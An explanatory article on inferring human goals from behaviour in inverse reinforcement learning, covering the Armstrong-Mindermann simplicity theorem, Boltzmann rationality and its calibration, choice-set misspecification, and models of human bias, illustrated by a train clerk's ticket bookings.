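The result follows from comparing a reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. Under $R$, the system's regret is the best possible score minus its own. Under $-R$, the best policy is the one that scores worst under $R$, so the regret is the system's score under $R$ minus the worst possible score. The two regrets add up to the full range from worst to best, so one of them must be at least half that range. Choosing the $R$ with the widest range gives the theorem.

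The tickets follow the same pattern, since each ticket's values under the two goals add up to 2. Always booking the cheaper journey with one change earns 1 under either goal, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. No other booking rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

Many of these explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

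- An indifferent planner paired with zero reward. The person wants nothing and just behaves as they do.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. Here the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did.
- The mirror image of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

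The three absurd pairs cannot be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few lines added to the shortest program for that pair apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the person's policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs.

The same trick works on the correct explanation. Adding a minus sign to the person's true reward function and a second one inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the person's goals and their exact opposite have almost the same complexity. A system that inferred the opposite goals would work against the person with full confidence.

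Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that fits human judgements about rationality, is probably much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to include the details of human bias. For example, they cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and sometimes within one conversation. And people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating goals from errors.

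### Testing the argument

The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour is complex, but so is the behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by running something like a human planner on something like human goals. The absurd pairs of planner and goals would then have to contain that same program plus a little extra code, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest.

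Even then, its advantage would be small. Suppose the observer halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program, and the two minus signs add four bits. The true goals then start out 16 times as probable as their opposite, so the opposite has a probability of about 6% if these are the only two candidates. Since both predict the same behaviour, observing more of it never lowers that figure.

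Explaining a person's behaviour has a different purpose from explaining the physical world, so the argument does not imply that simplicity is useless in physics. One might also object that it does, because a physicist could describe the universe as having no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But a physical theory that predicts everything correctly has achieved most of its purpose, while the observer in this argument can already predict everything the person will do. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the point of attributing preferences to people is to be able to satisfy them, and the description that predicts best need not serve that purpose.

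Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could encode the reasonable pair as the single character 0 and make all its rivals enormously long. Their result covers languages in which the few operations they need, such as picking the largest item in a list, take little code. Ordinary languages meet this condition. To choose a language that favours the right pair, a designer would have to know what that pair looks like, so the choice would be an implicit assumption about people. Counting running time as well as length does not make simplicity pick out the right pair either, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

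The argument depends most on the premise that the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be any function from rewards to policies, including one that ignores the reward. Nobody interprets other people that way in ordinary life. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely work out what others are trying to do, even when those others fail.

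Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that, because the theorem applies to human observers too, people who agree about each other's goals must share "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and people could not have learned them from observation alone. People may get some of these assumptions from knowing their own minds, but using oneself as a model for others also assumes that others are similar.

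Such assumptions are easy to overlook, as a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win Bob's money and have inferred from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident play that he does have them.

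If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code might see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. If Alice is human, an observer could watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Most people would find her play in that hand decisive only because they assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and knows how to get it.

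### Why better prediction does not help

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this version easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

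Christiano argues that an accurate model of an expert is enough if a system only needs to match the expert. A system that should do better must separate the behaviour worth keeping from the expert's mistakes. The model of mistakes supplies the information needed to do this, so he writes that it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

The usual methods of machine learning cannot supply such a model, because they reward accurate prediction, and a learned model can predict a mistake perfectly without marking it as a mistake. Christiano also doubts that researchers can write the model by hand, because he expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising does not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people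 mean by their goals.

The chess models that outplayed the people they copied did so at a lowered temperature, which amounts to assuming that the most common move is right and the rest are mistakes. Nobody gave the models an explicit theory of human error, but that assumption is a simple one, so their success doesn't show that behaviour alone can settle the goal.

Christiano grants that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Several replies try to make the problem smaller:

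- A system could treat easy decisions as better evidence than hard ones. A clerk who picks a £20 fare over a £30 fare for the same train shows a preference. One who misses a saving hidden among hundreds of ticket combinations may just not have found it.
- It could give people more information and more time to think, and extrapolate from how their choices change, instead of labelling their mistakes.
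- It could model only the errors that matter for avoiding disasters, and leave questions of taste open.
- Where a preference is unclear, it could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves, as one reader suggested under Christiano's post.

The first two replies still depend on an assumption about people, either that they mostly get easy choices right or that reflection brings them closer to what they want. Both assumptions are more plausible than a complete theory of human error, but either can fail when people are tired or manipulated. The other two replies do not aim to recover the whole goal, which may be acceptable for a system that doesn't need it.

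### What can break the tie

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that passive records alone cannot always identify the right action. Suppose that two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records must behave identically in both worlds. Its chances of choosing the right action in each cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are. The paper lists reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible as ways to distinguish the two.

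Restricting the possible worlds means assuming something about people, such as that the clerk usually books the best ticket for the goal. A wrong assumption can be worse than none because it leads to a confident answer that may be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of behaviour tolerate few kinds of error.

The observer could also ask the clerk. Suppose clerks describe their goals correctly nine times in ten, and this one says the goal is to save money. If the bookings fit both goals equally well and the goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the clerk is trying to save money rises to 90%. But speaking is behaviour too, and the 90% comes entirely from the assumption about clerks' honesty and self-knowledge. A clerk whose manager is listening might claim to be saving money in either case, so the statement would not help the observer tell which goal the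 clerk has.

Sometimes the observer already knows the goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis, where the server wants to win the point, so an analyst can use the choice of serve to study the server's beliefs instead. The clerk's manager could similarly set a known goal for one week by offering a bonus for cheap tickets. If the clerk still books direct trains six times in ten, the layout of the page is the likely reason, and the earlier bookings are little evidence of wanting to save time. This inference also assumes that the clerk makes the same kinds of mistake in an ordinary week as in a bonus week.

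## Boltzmann rationality: better choices are likelier

Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume something about mistakes. The most widely used assumption is Boltzmann rationality. Under it, a person may choose any option but is likelier to choose a better one, so expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If option $c$ has value $V_R(c)$ under the reward function $R$, then

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta V_R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta V_R(c')}},$$

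where the sum runs over every option the person could have chosen. The number $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person picks only the best options.

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the sum and leaves

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta (V(a) - V(b))}.$$

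With $\beta = 1$, each extra unit of value makes an option about 2.7 times as likely.

### The ten tickets under the formula

If the train clerk wants to save time, the direct train, the cheaper journey with one change and the late-night bargain are worth 2, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the clerk books the three types with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the clerk wants to save money, the probabilities are reversed.

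Each direct ticket is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely under "time" as under "money". A late-night bargain is $e^2$ times as likely under "money", and a journey with one change is equally likely under both. Six direct tickets against one bargain leave five factors of $e^2$, so the ten bookings together are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely under "time". An observer who began with even odds now gives "money" a probability below 0.005%.

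That confidence depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Direct, if saving time | One change, if saving time | Late-night, if saving time | Odds for "time" after ten bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 148 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 485 million to 1 |

With infinite $\beta$ there is no answer at all, because neither goal could produce a mixture of tickets.

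At $\beta = 1$, a clerk who wants to save time should book about 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9 tickets of the three types in every ten, which is close to the actual 6, 3 and 1. But a clerk who wants to save money and has a $\beta$ of −1, which makes worse tickets more likely, would produce exactly the same probabilities. The Boltzmann model rules out this explanation by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. That assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time, but the bookings provide no evidence for it.

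### Where the exponential comes from

The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose 1959 theory of choice rests on the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the path from this axiom to the formula used in robotics. Under Luce's axiom, each option has a positive desirability, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to that number. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Boltzmann formula.

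The exponential itself follows from a slightly stronger axiom, as Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows. Suppose that the ratio $P(a)/P(b)$ depends only on the difference in value between $a$ and $b$, through some function $\psi$. With three options, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ times the ratio of $b$ to $c$ must equal the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

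If better options must also be likelier, the only functions that satisfy this are the exponentials $e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$. (With only two options the equation places no restriction on $\psi$, and many other formulas would do.)

Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. The derivation shows how people would choose if they obeyed the axioms, but whether they do is an empirical question.

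Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a different justification, which needs no axiom about menus. They imagine a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average quality, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the choices as evenly as possible. In that sense it adds the least further information about how the person errs. It is a good default when we know nothing else about the errors, but a poor one when we know that they have a pattern.

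### From single choices to whole routes

Most demonstrations consist of many actions. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL applies the formula at every step. It defines the value of an action as $Q^*(s,a)$, the reward a person could collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the demonstration, then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over reward functions.

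Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, in which the options are entire routes and each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the observed routes most probable. When chance affects where an action leads, nobody can pick a whole route in advance, so researchers use a causal version in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

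The two methods can make different predictions about the same driver. Suppose one road leads to a single route home worth 2, and another leads to ten routes worth 1 each. With $\beta = 1$, the step-by-step model gives the first road a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%. The maximum-entropy model sums the weights of all the routes, which gives the first road $e^2/(e^2 + 10e^1)$, or 21%. A maximum-entropy demonstrator may therefore take the worse road most of the time, just because it leads to more routes.

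### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

People reveal what they want in other ways than by doing the task. Jeon and colleagues noticed that the Boltzmann formula covers many of these once an engineer specifies two things: the set of options the person was choosing from, and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The translation is necessary because a reward function scores robot behaviour and cannot score a sentence or a push. A person's choice $c^*$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ then has probability

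$$P(c^* \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}.$$

Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice.

| Feedback | Options the person had | What an option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible route | That route |
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The preferred route |
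| Correction by pushing | Every possible push | The robot's route, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stop here, or carry on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | Any route that complies, with equal probability |

Suppose that stopping the robot with the off switch is worth 0, and that letting it carry on is worth −3 if it is about to spill coffee and +1 if its path is safe. With $\beta = 1$, a person presses the switch 95% of the time when a spill is coming and 27% of the time when the path is safe. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing a press raises the robot's estimate of the probability of a spill to 78%. Seeing the person leave the switch alone lowers it to 6%, so the robot can learn from a person who does nothing.

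The set of options also affects what an instruction means. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula compares the instruction with others the person could have given, so it lowers the probability that they meant "Stand still".

Different kinds of evidence are combined by multiplying their likelihoods, and each kind can have its own $\beta$. Even the decision to press the switch instead of pushing the arm can count as a choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this scheme to describe six types of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) also builds on it, and uses simulated people with separate $\beta$ values for demonstrations and preferences to test a method for learning from several types of feedback.

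### Measuring beta

In the formula, $\beta$ appears only as a multiplier of the value. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves each probability unchanged, so an observer can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones, however many choices they see. This doesn't matter if the observer is free to rescale the reward. In the ticket example, though, the two candidate goals have fixed values, and $\beta$ determines how fast the observer becomes certain.

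Many researchers have left $\beta$ at 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured it instead. They gave a person a known goal, recorded the choices, and picked the $\beta$ that made those choices most probable. This is the value at which the model's average reward equals the person's.

If the clerk's manager asked for fast journeys and the clerk booked in the usual 60/30/10 mix, the clerk would earn 1.5 per ticket. The matching $\beta$ is about 0.83, which cuts the odds for "time" in the original ten bookings from 22,000 to 1 to about 4,200 to 1. If the manager asked for cheap journeys instead and the mix stayed the same, the clerk would earn 0.5 per ticket, less than the 1 from random booking, and the best non-negative value would be $\beta = 0$. An observer who used that value would learn nothing from the original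 bookings, which is a much smaller error than being nearly certain of the wrong goal.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on simulated people who navigated a grid of coloured squares. The learner saw five choices for each of four known goals, then five choices for an unknown one, and weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the fitted $\beta$ worked much better than a default of 1 and about as well as the true value. It also helped with some simulated biases, but not all.

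They found that setting $\beta$ too low is safer than setting it too high. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any $\beta$, and a low $\beta$ only makes the learner less confident. If the person does err, a mistake that lowers value by $\Delta$ makes the observed choice at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ as probable as the best one under the true reward function. If $\Delta = 2$, this limit is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ but 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$. A learner that assumes people are nearly perfect can therefore almost rule out the true reward function after a single mistake.

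Calibration requires people to adopt a goal on request and to make their usual mistakes while pursuing it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange outside an experiment.

### Options that resemble each other

Luce's axiom clearly fails when some options are nearly identical. Bobu and colleagues describe two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more paths are added that barely differ from the one on the right, the model gives each of the four paths 25%, so the predicted chance of going left halves even though the left path hasn't changed.

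Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction online with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. In the group that saw only one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw three good paths on the right. Based on the first group's figure, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

Their alternative model, LESS, divides the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

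$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')},$$

where $s(\xi, \xi')$ is the similarity between two paths. Three identical paths then share the probability of one. LESS predicted 47.5% for the second group, and with only 37 people in that group the gap between 47.5% and 41% could easily be chance. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two.

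The same flaw can distort inferences about goals. Suppose the booking site lists each direct train as three departures, at 9:05, 9:35 and 10:05, all equally fast. With $\beta = 1$, the clerk's ten bookings now favour "time" by only about 24 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, because the extra listings make a clerk who wants to save money more likely to book a direct train by mistake. This correction is sensible if the clerk picks from the individual lines on the page, but if the clerk first decides what kind of ticket to buy and then picks a departure, the ratio should stay at 22,000 to 1.

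In robotics the options form a continuum, so engineers usually have to compare a sample of them. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. In the laptop task, when the researchers inferred a person's preferences from a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model across different samples of up to 100 alternative paths. The difference vanished with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

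Consistent results can still be inaccurate, and nobody knew these people's true reward functions. In simulations where the researchers did know them, each model worked better on demonstrators who followed it. LESS also requires the designer to choose which features make two paths similar, and that choice can be wrong too.

### Options the person never considered

The sum in the formula runs over the options the person had, which the observer of a demonstration must guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

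To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Each simulated person chose the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. Regret was the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The typical mistake about the set did no harm, and median regret was zero in every condition. The averages differed widely, though:

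- When the person had considered the best route, and the robot's set included everything the person had considered plus some further routes, average regret was −0.04, so the mistake helped very slightly.
- When the robot's set included everything the person had considered plus a better route that they had missed, average regret was 0.228.
- When the person had missed the best route and had also considered routes that the robot left out, average regret was 2.059, and in one case it reached 24.7.

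In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot's set contained that route but not the worse ones the person had rejected. The person therefore seemed to have deliberately picked the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they wanted to take long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume a large set of options. If the robot's set includes everything the person considered, it also includes whatever the person rejected, so the chosen route cannot look like the worst option. This does not hold when the person considered only one option.

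The clerk may be such a case. Suppose that on six occasions the clerk saw only the direct train at the top of the page, and on the other four looked at the whole list. A lone option is chosen with probability 1 under any goal, so the six direct tickets are no evidence of the clerk's goal. The three journeys with one change are neutral, and the late-night bargain favours "money" by 7.4 to 1. With the same ten bookings and the same $\beta$, the odds have gone from 22,000 to 1 for the other goal to 7.4 to 1 for "money", solely because the observer has changed the assumption about which trains the clerk looked at.

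Showing the clerk two tickets side by side and asking which one they prefer would largely avoid the problem, because the observer would then know the options.

### One beta for everything

Some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others, but using a single $\beta$ assumes that a person is always equally careful, whatever they are doing. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to control a marker on a grid with deliberately slippery controls, and also to say which of two routes was better. The comparisons were nearly always right, so fitting $\beta$ for them made little difference. For the demonstrations, a fitted $\beta$ worked better than the default, and the gain was largest when the system could also choose which kind of feedback to request.

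The best kind of feedback to request depends on $\beta$. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons later on. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, however, comparisons were more informative from the start if people were error-prone enough. A careless demonstration may reveal nothing about the features that matter, while the designer of a comparison can make the two routes differ in exactly those features.

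People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model describes a failure to optimise, not learning. The paper models learning by having the person choose according to an estimate of the reward that becomes more accurate over time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of a language model's outputs, $\beta$ usually stays fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different value for each comparison, depending on how reliable the person's answer is likely to be.

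Care can also vary within a single action. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm with a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own coefficient, so that the probability of a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

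where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ affects behaviour. If it is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop or may just have been busy with the cup, and a robot that assumes one $\beta$ for all features will conclude that they don't care.

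To resolve this, Merker and colleagues' system looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since a feature that someone attends to varies little. It then identifies which feature is uncertain and requests new demonstrations. When learning from these, it assigns a high $\beta_i$ to the named feature and a low one to the others. In simulations that began with ten demonstrations and one or two neglected features, up to five targeted demonstrations usually recovered the reward better than demonstrations requested for randomly chosen features.

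They also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. Everyone knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and people. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions:

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
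| named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The gain is small but statistically clear. Most of it came from a better assumption about what people were attending to, and naming the feature gave the researchers a reason to make that assumption. When Merker and colleagues learned from the demonstrations in the third condition without adjusting the coefficients, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the adjusted coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The researchers supplied the correct feature every time, so the study did not test whether the system can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

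### How wrong the model can be

No simple formula fits people exactly, so in practice we need to know which departures from Boltzmann rationality are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this exactly for a learner that has unlimited data and settles on a reward function under which its model reproduces the observed behaviour.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality ends up with the right optimal policy if and only if, in every situation, the best actions are the ones the person takes most often. This result also requires every action to have some chance of occurring. The probabilities can otherwise be anything. Suppose a clerk who wants to save time books direct trains 40% of the time, late-night bargains 35% and journeys with one change 25%. The clerk is not Boltzmann-rational, but the learner would still correctly book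 direct trains.

Getting the person's full ranking of policies right, not just the best one, is far more demanding because the person must be exactly Boltzmann-rational. The learner can still have the wrong $\beta$, since that only rescales the inferred reward. The clerk's 60/30/10 mix is nearly Boltzmann-rational, but it still leads the learner to a wrong ranking. If the goal is saving time, a journey with one change is worth 1, the same as a coin toss between a direct train and a late-night bargain. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ infers values from the logarithms of the shares. With the late-night bargain set to zero, it values the direct train at $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ and the journey with one change at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The coin toss is then worth only 0.90, so the learner wrongly ranks it below the journey with one change. The learner would still choose the right ticket, but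 it could choose badly if direct trains sold out and it had to weigh gambles.

A learner that assumes perfect optimality treats the actions it observes in a situation as exactly the best ones, so its inference is wrong if they aren't. After seeing the clerk book all three types of ticket, it would conclude that all three are equally good.

These results show that the Boltzmann model is a clear improvement on assuming perfection but can do little about systematic mistakes. The condition for finding the right optimal policy is that the most common action is the best one, and a low-temperature copy succeeds under the same condition. So in the situations where the demonstrations took place, and with unlimited data, Boltzmann inference corrects no error that a simple vote would miss. If the clerk wants to save money but usually takes the direct train at the top of the page, both methods book direct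 trains. Inference adds the ability to apply a goal in new situations and to combine it with other kinds of evidence.

A learned reward can fail when the environment or the discount rate, which represents the person's patience, changes slightly. Skalse and Abate prove in their later, longer paper that it can also fail badly if the learner starts out slightly wrong about either one, or if the observed behaviour contains small errors. The proof for errors in behaviour relies on people who barely care about any outcome, so their choices are nearly random whatever they want. A learner that can rule out such faint preferences is therefore in a better position than the theorem suggests.

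## Modelling particular human errors

An observer who knows that the clerk tends to take the direct train at the top of the page can include that habit in the behaviour model.

Suppose the clerk takes the first-listed direct train on 60% of bookings, whatever the goal, and on the other 40% reads the whole list and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. Under either goal, the probability of a direct ticket is then 0.6 plus 0.4 times its Boltzmann probability, and the probability of any other ticket is 0.4 times its Boltzmann probability.

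| Ticket | Times booked | Probability if saving time | Probability if saving money | Ratio, time to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.665 = 0.866 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.090 = 0.636 | 1.362 |
| Cheaper, one change | 3 | 0.4 × 0.245 = 0.098 | 0.4 × 0.245 = 0.098 | 1 |
| Late-night bargain | 1 | 0.4 × 0.090 = 0.036 | 0.4 × 0.665 = 0.266 | 0.135 |

A direct ticket used to be 7.4 times as likely under "time" as under "money", and is now only 1.36 times as likely. The late-night bargain is still 7.4 times as likely under "money", because the clerk buys one only after reading the list. The ten bookings together give odds for "time" of

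$$1.362^6 \times 1^3 \times 0.135 \approx 6.38 \times 0.135 \approx 0.86.$$

The plain Boltzmann model gave odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of "time". With the habit included, the odds are 0.86 to 1, so an observer who started with even odds ends at 46% for "time" and 54% for "money".

But the observer needs a reason to believe in the habit, and these ten bookings don't provide one. They are about seven times as likely under the plain Boltzmann model with a clerk who wants to save time as under the habit model with a clerk who wants to save money, mainly because the habit model predicts one journey with a change in every ten bookings and the clerk booked three. An observer who gives the habit a 50% chance beforehand ends up with a probability of about 11% for "money". A week of bookings with a known goal would be better evidence about the habit.

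### Plans that people later abandon

Most IRL methods assume that people discount exponentially, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. Hyperbolic discounting fits the results of experiments on people better. It uses a weight such as $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how steeply the weight falls. With $k = 1$ and time in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and so switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

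Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Again with $k = 1$, someone standing at the desk values the whole plan at

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

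which beats going home for 0. Once they have paid, exercising is the next step, and the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$. So they go home. An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat the purchase as a slip, or conclude that the person likes owning a membership card.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds hyperbolic discounting into a model of behaviour and uses the model to infer preferences. In its example, Alice and Beth each walk to lunch in a small town. Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and reaches the café.

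In the model, both women choose each step by the Boltzmann rule, using discounted values, but they predict their own later choices differently. Alice is "naive" and plans as if her future self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth is "sophisticated", meaning she correctly expects that a nearby doughnut will tempt her and plans around it.

The observer doesn't know in advance which type a person is, so Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to jointly infer the type, the values of the restaurants, the discount parameter $k$, the amount of random error and the person's beliefs. Alice's walk implies either that she makes many random errors or that she is naive. If she is naive, the walk puts both a lower and an upper bound on how strongly she prefers the café. She must value it more than a doughnut, or she would not have set off towards it, but not very much more, or she would have resisted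 the doughnut.

The model can also infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as random error.

Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 27 of them (54%) chose the café. This is hard to distinguish from an even split, so it gives the model little support beyond showing that many people don't just count visits. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. But the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences to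 recover, so these experiments test whether the model interprets behaviour as people do, and people's interpretations could also be wrong.

Researchers must also decide which preference counts as the intent. Evans and colleagues use the value before discounting, which treats the plan to eat at the café as the intent. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences reverse, the mathematics doesn't determine whether the best policy for the gym member is to exercise or to go home. They prove that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

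### False beliefs about the world

Someone can also pursue a goal sensibly on the basis of a mistaken belief. Suppose the town has a noodle shop that is closed. Beth may have taken her detour for noodles rather than doughnuts, found the shop shut, and settled for the café. The model from Evans and colleagues represents a belief as a probability for each possible state of the world, and the person updates these probabilities as they walk. Beth's route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles either way if she knew that it was closed.

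Seventy-one people wrote their own explanations of one walk or the other, without being told about the walker's tastes or knowledge. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

A belief can also be wrong about what actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Take someone who thinks that the "left" button moves a marker down. They press "left" to reach a target below, and an ordinary IRL algorithm concludes that they want something on the left. The method from Reddy and colleagues separates the belief from the goal in three steps:

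1. Record the person doing tasks whose goals are known.
2. Find the beliefs about each action's effects that make the recorded actions most probable.
3. Keep those beliefs fixed, and infer the goal of a new task.

One known task is usually not enough for the second step. With only one, the algorithm can explain any button press by supposing that the person thinks every button leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out.

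Reddy and colleagues simulated people on a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons. A standard IRL method failed to learn their rewards, but succeeded when given the learned beliefs. A method that tried to infer the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the three-step method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

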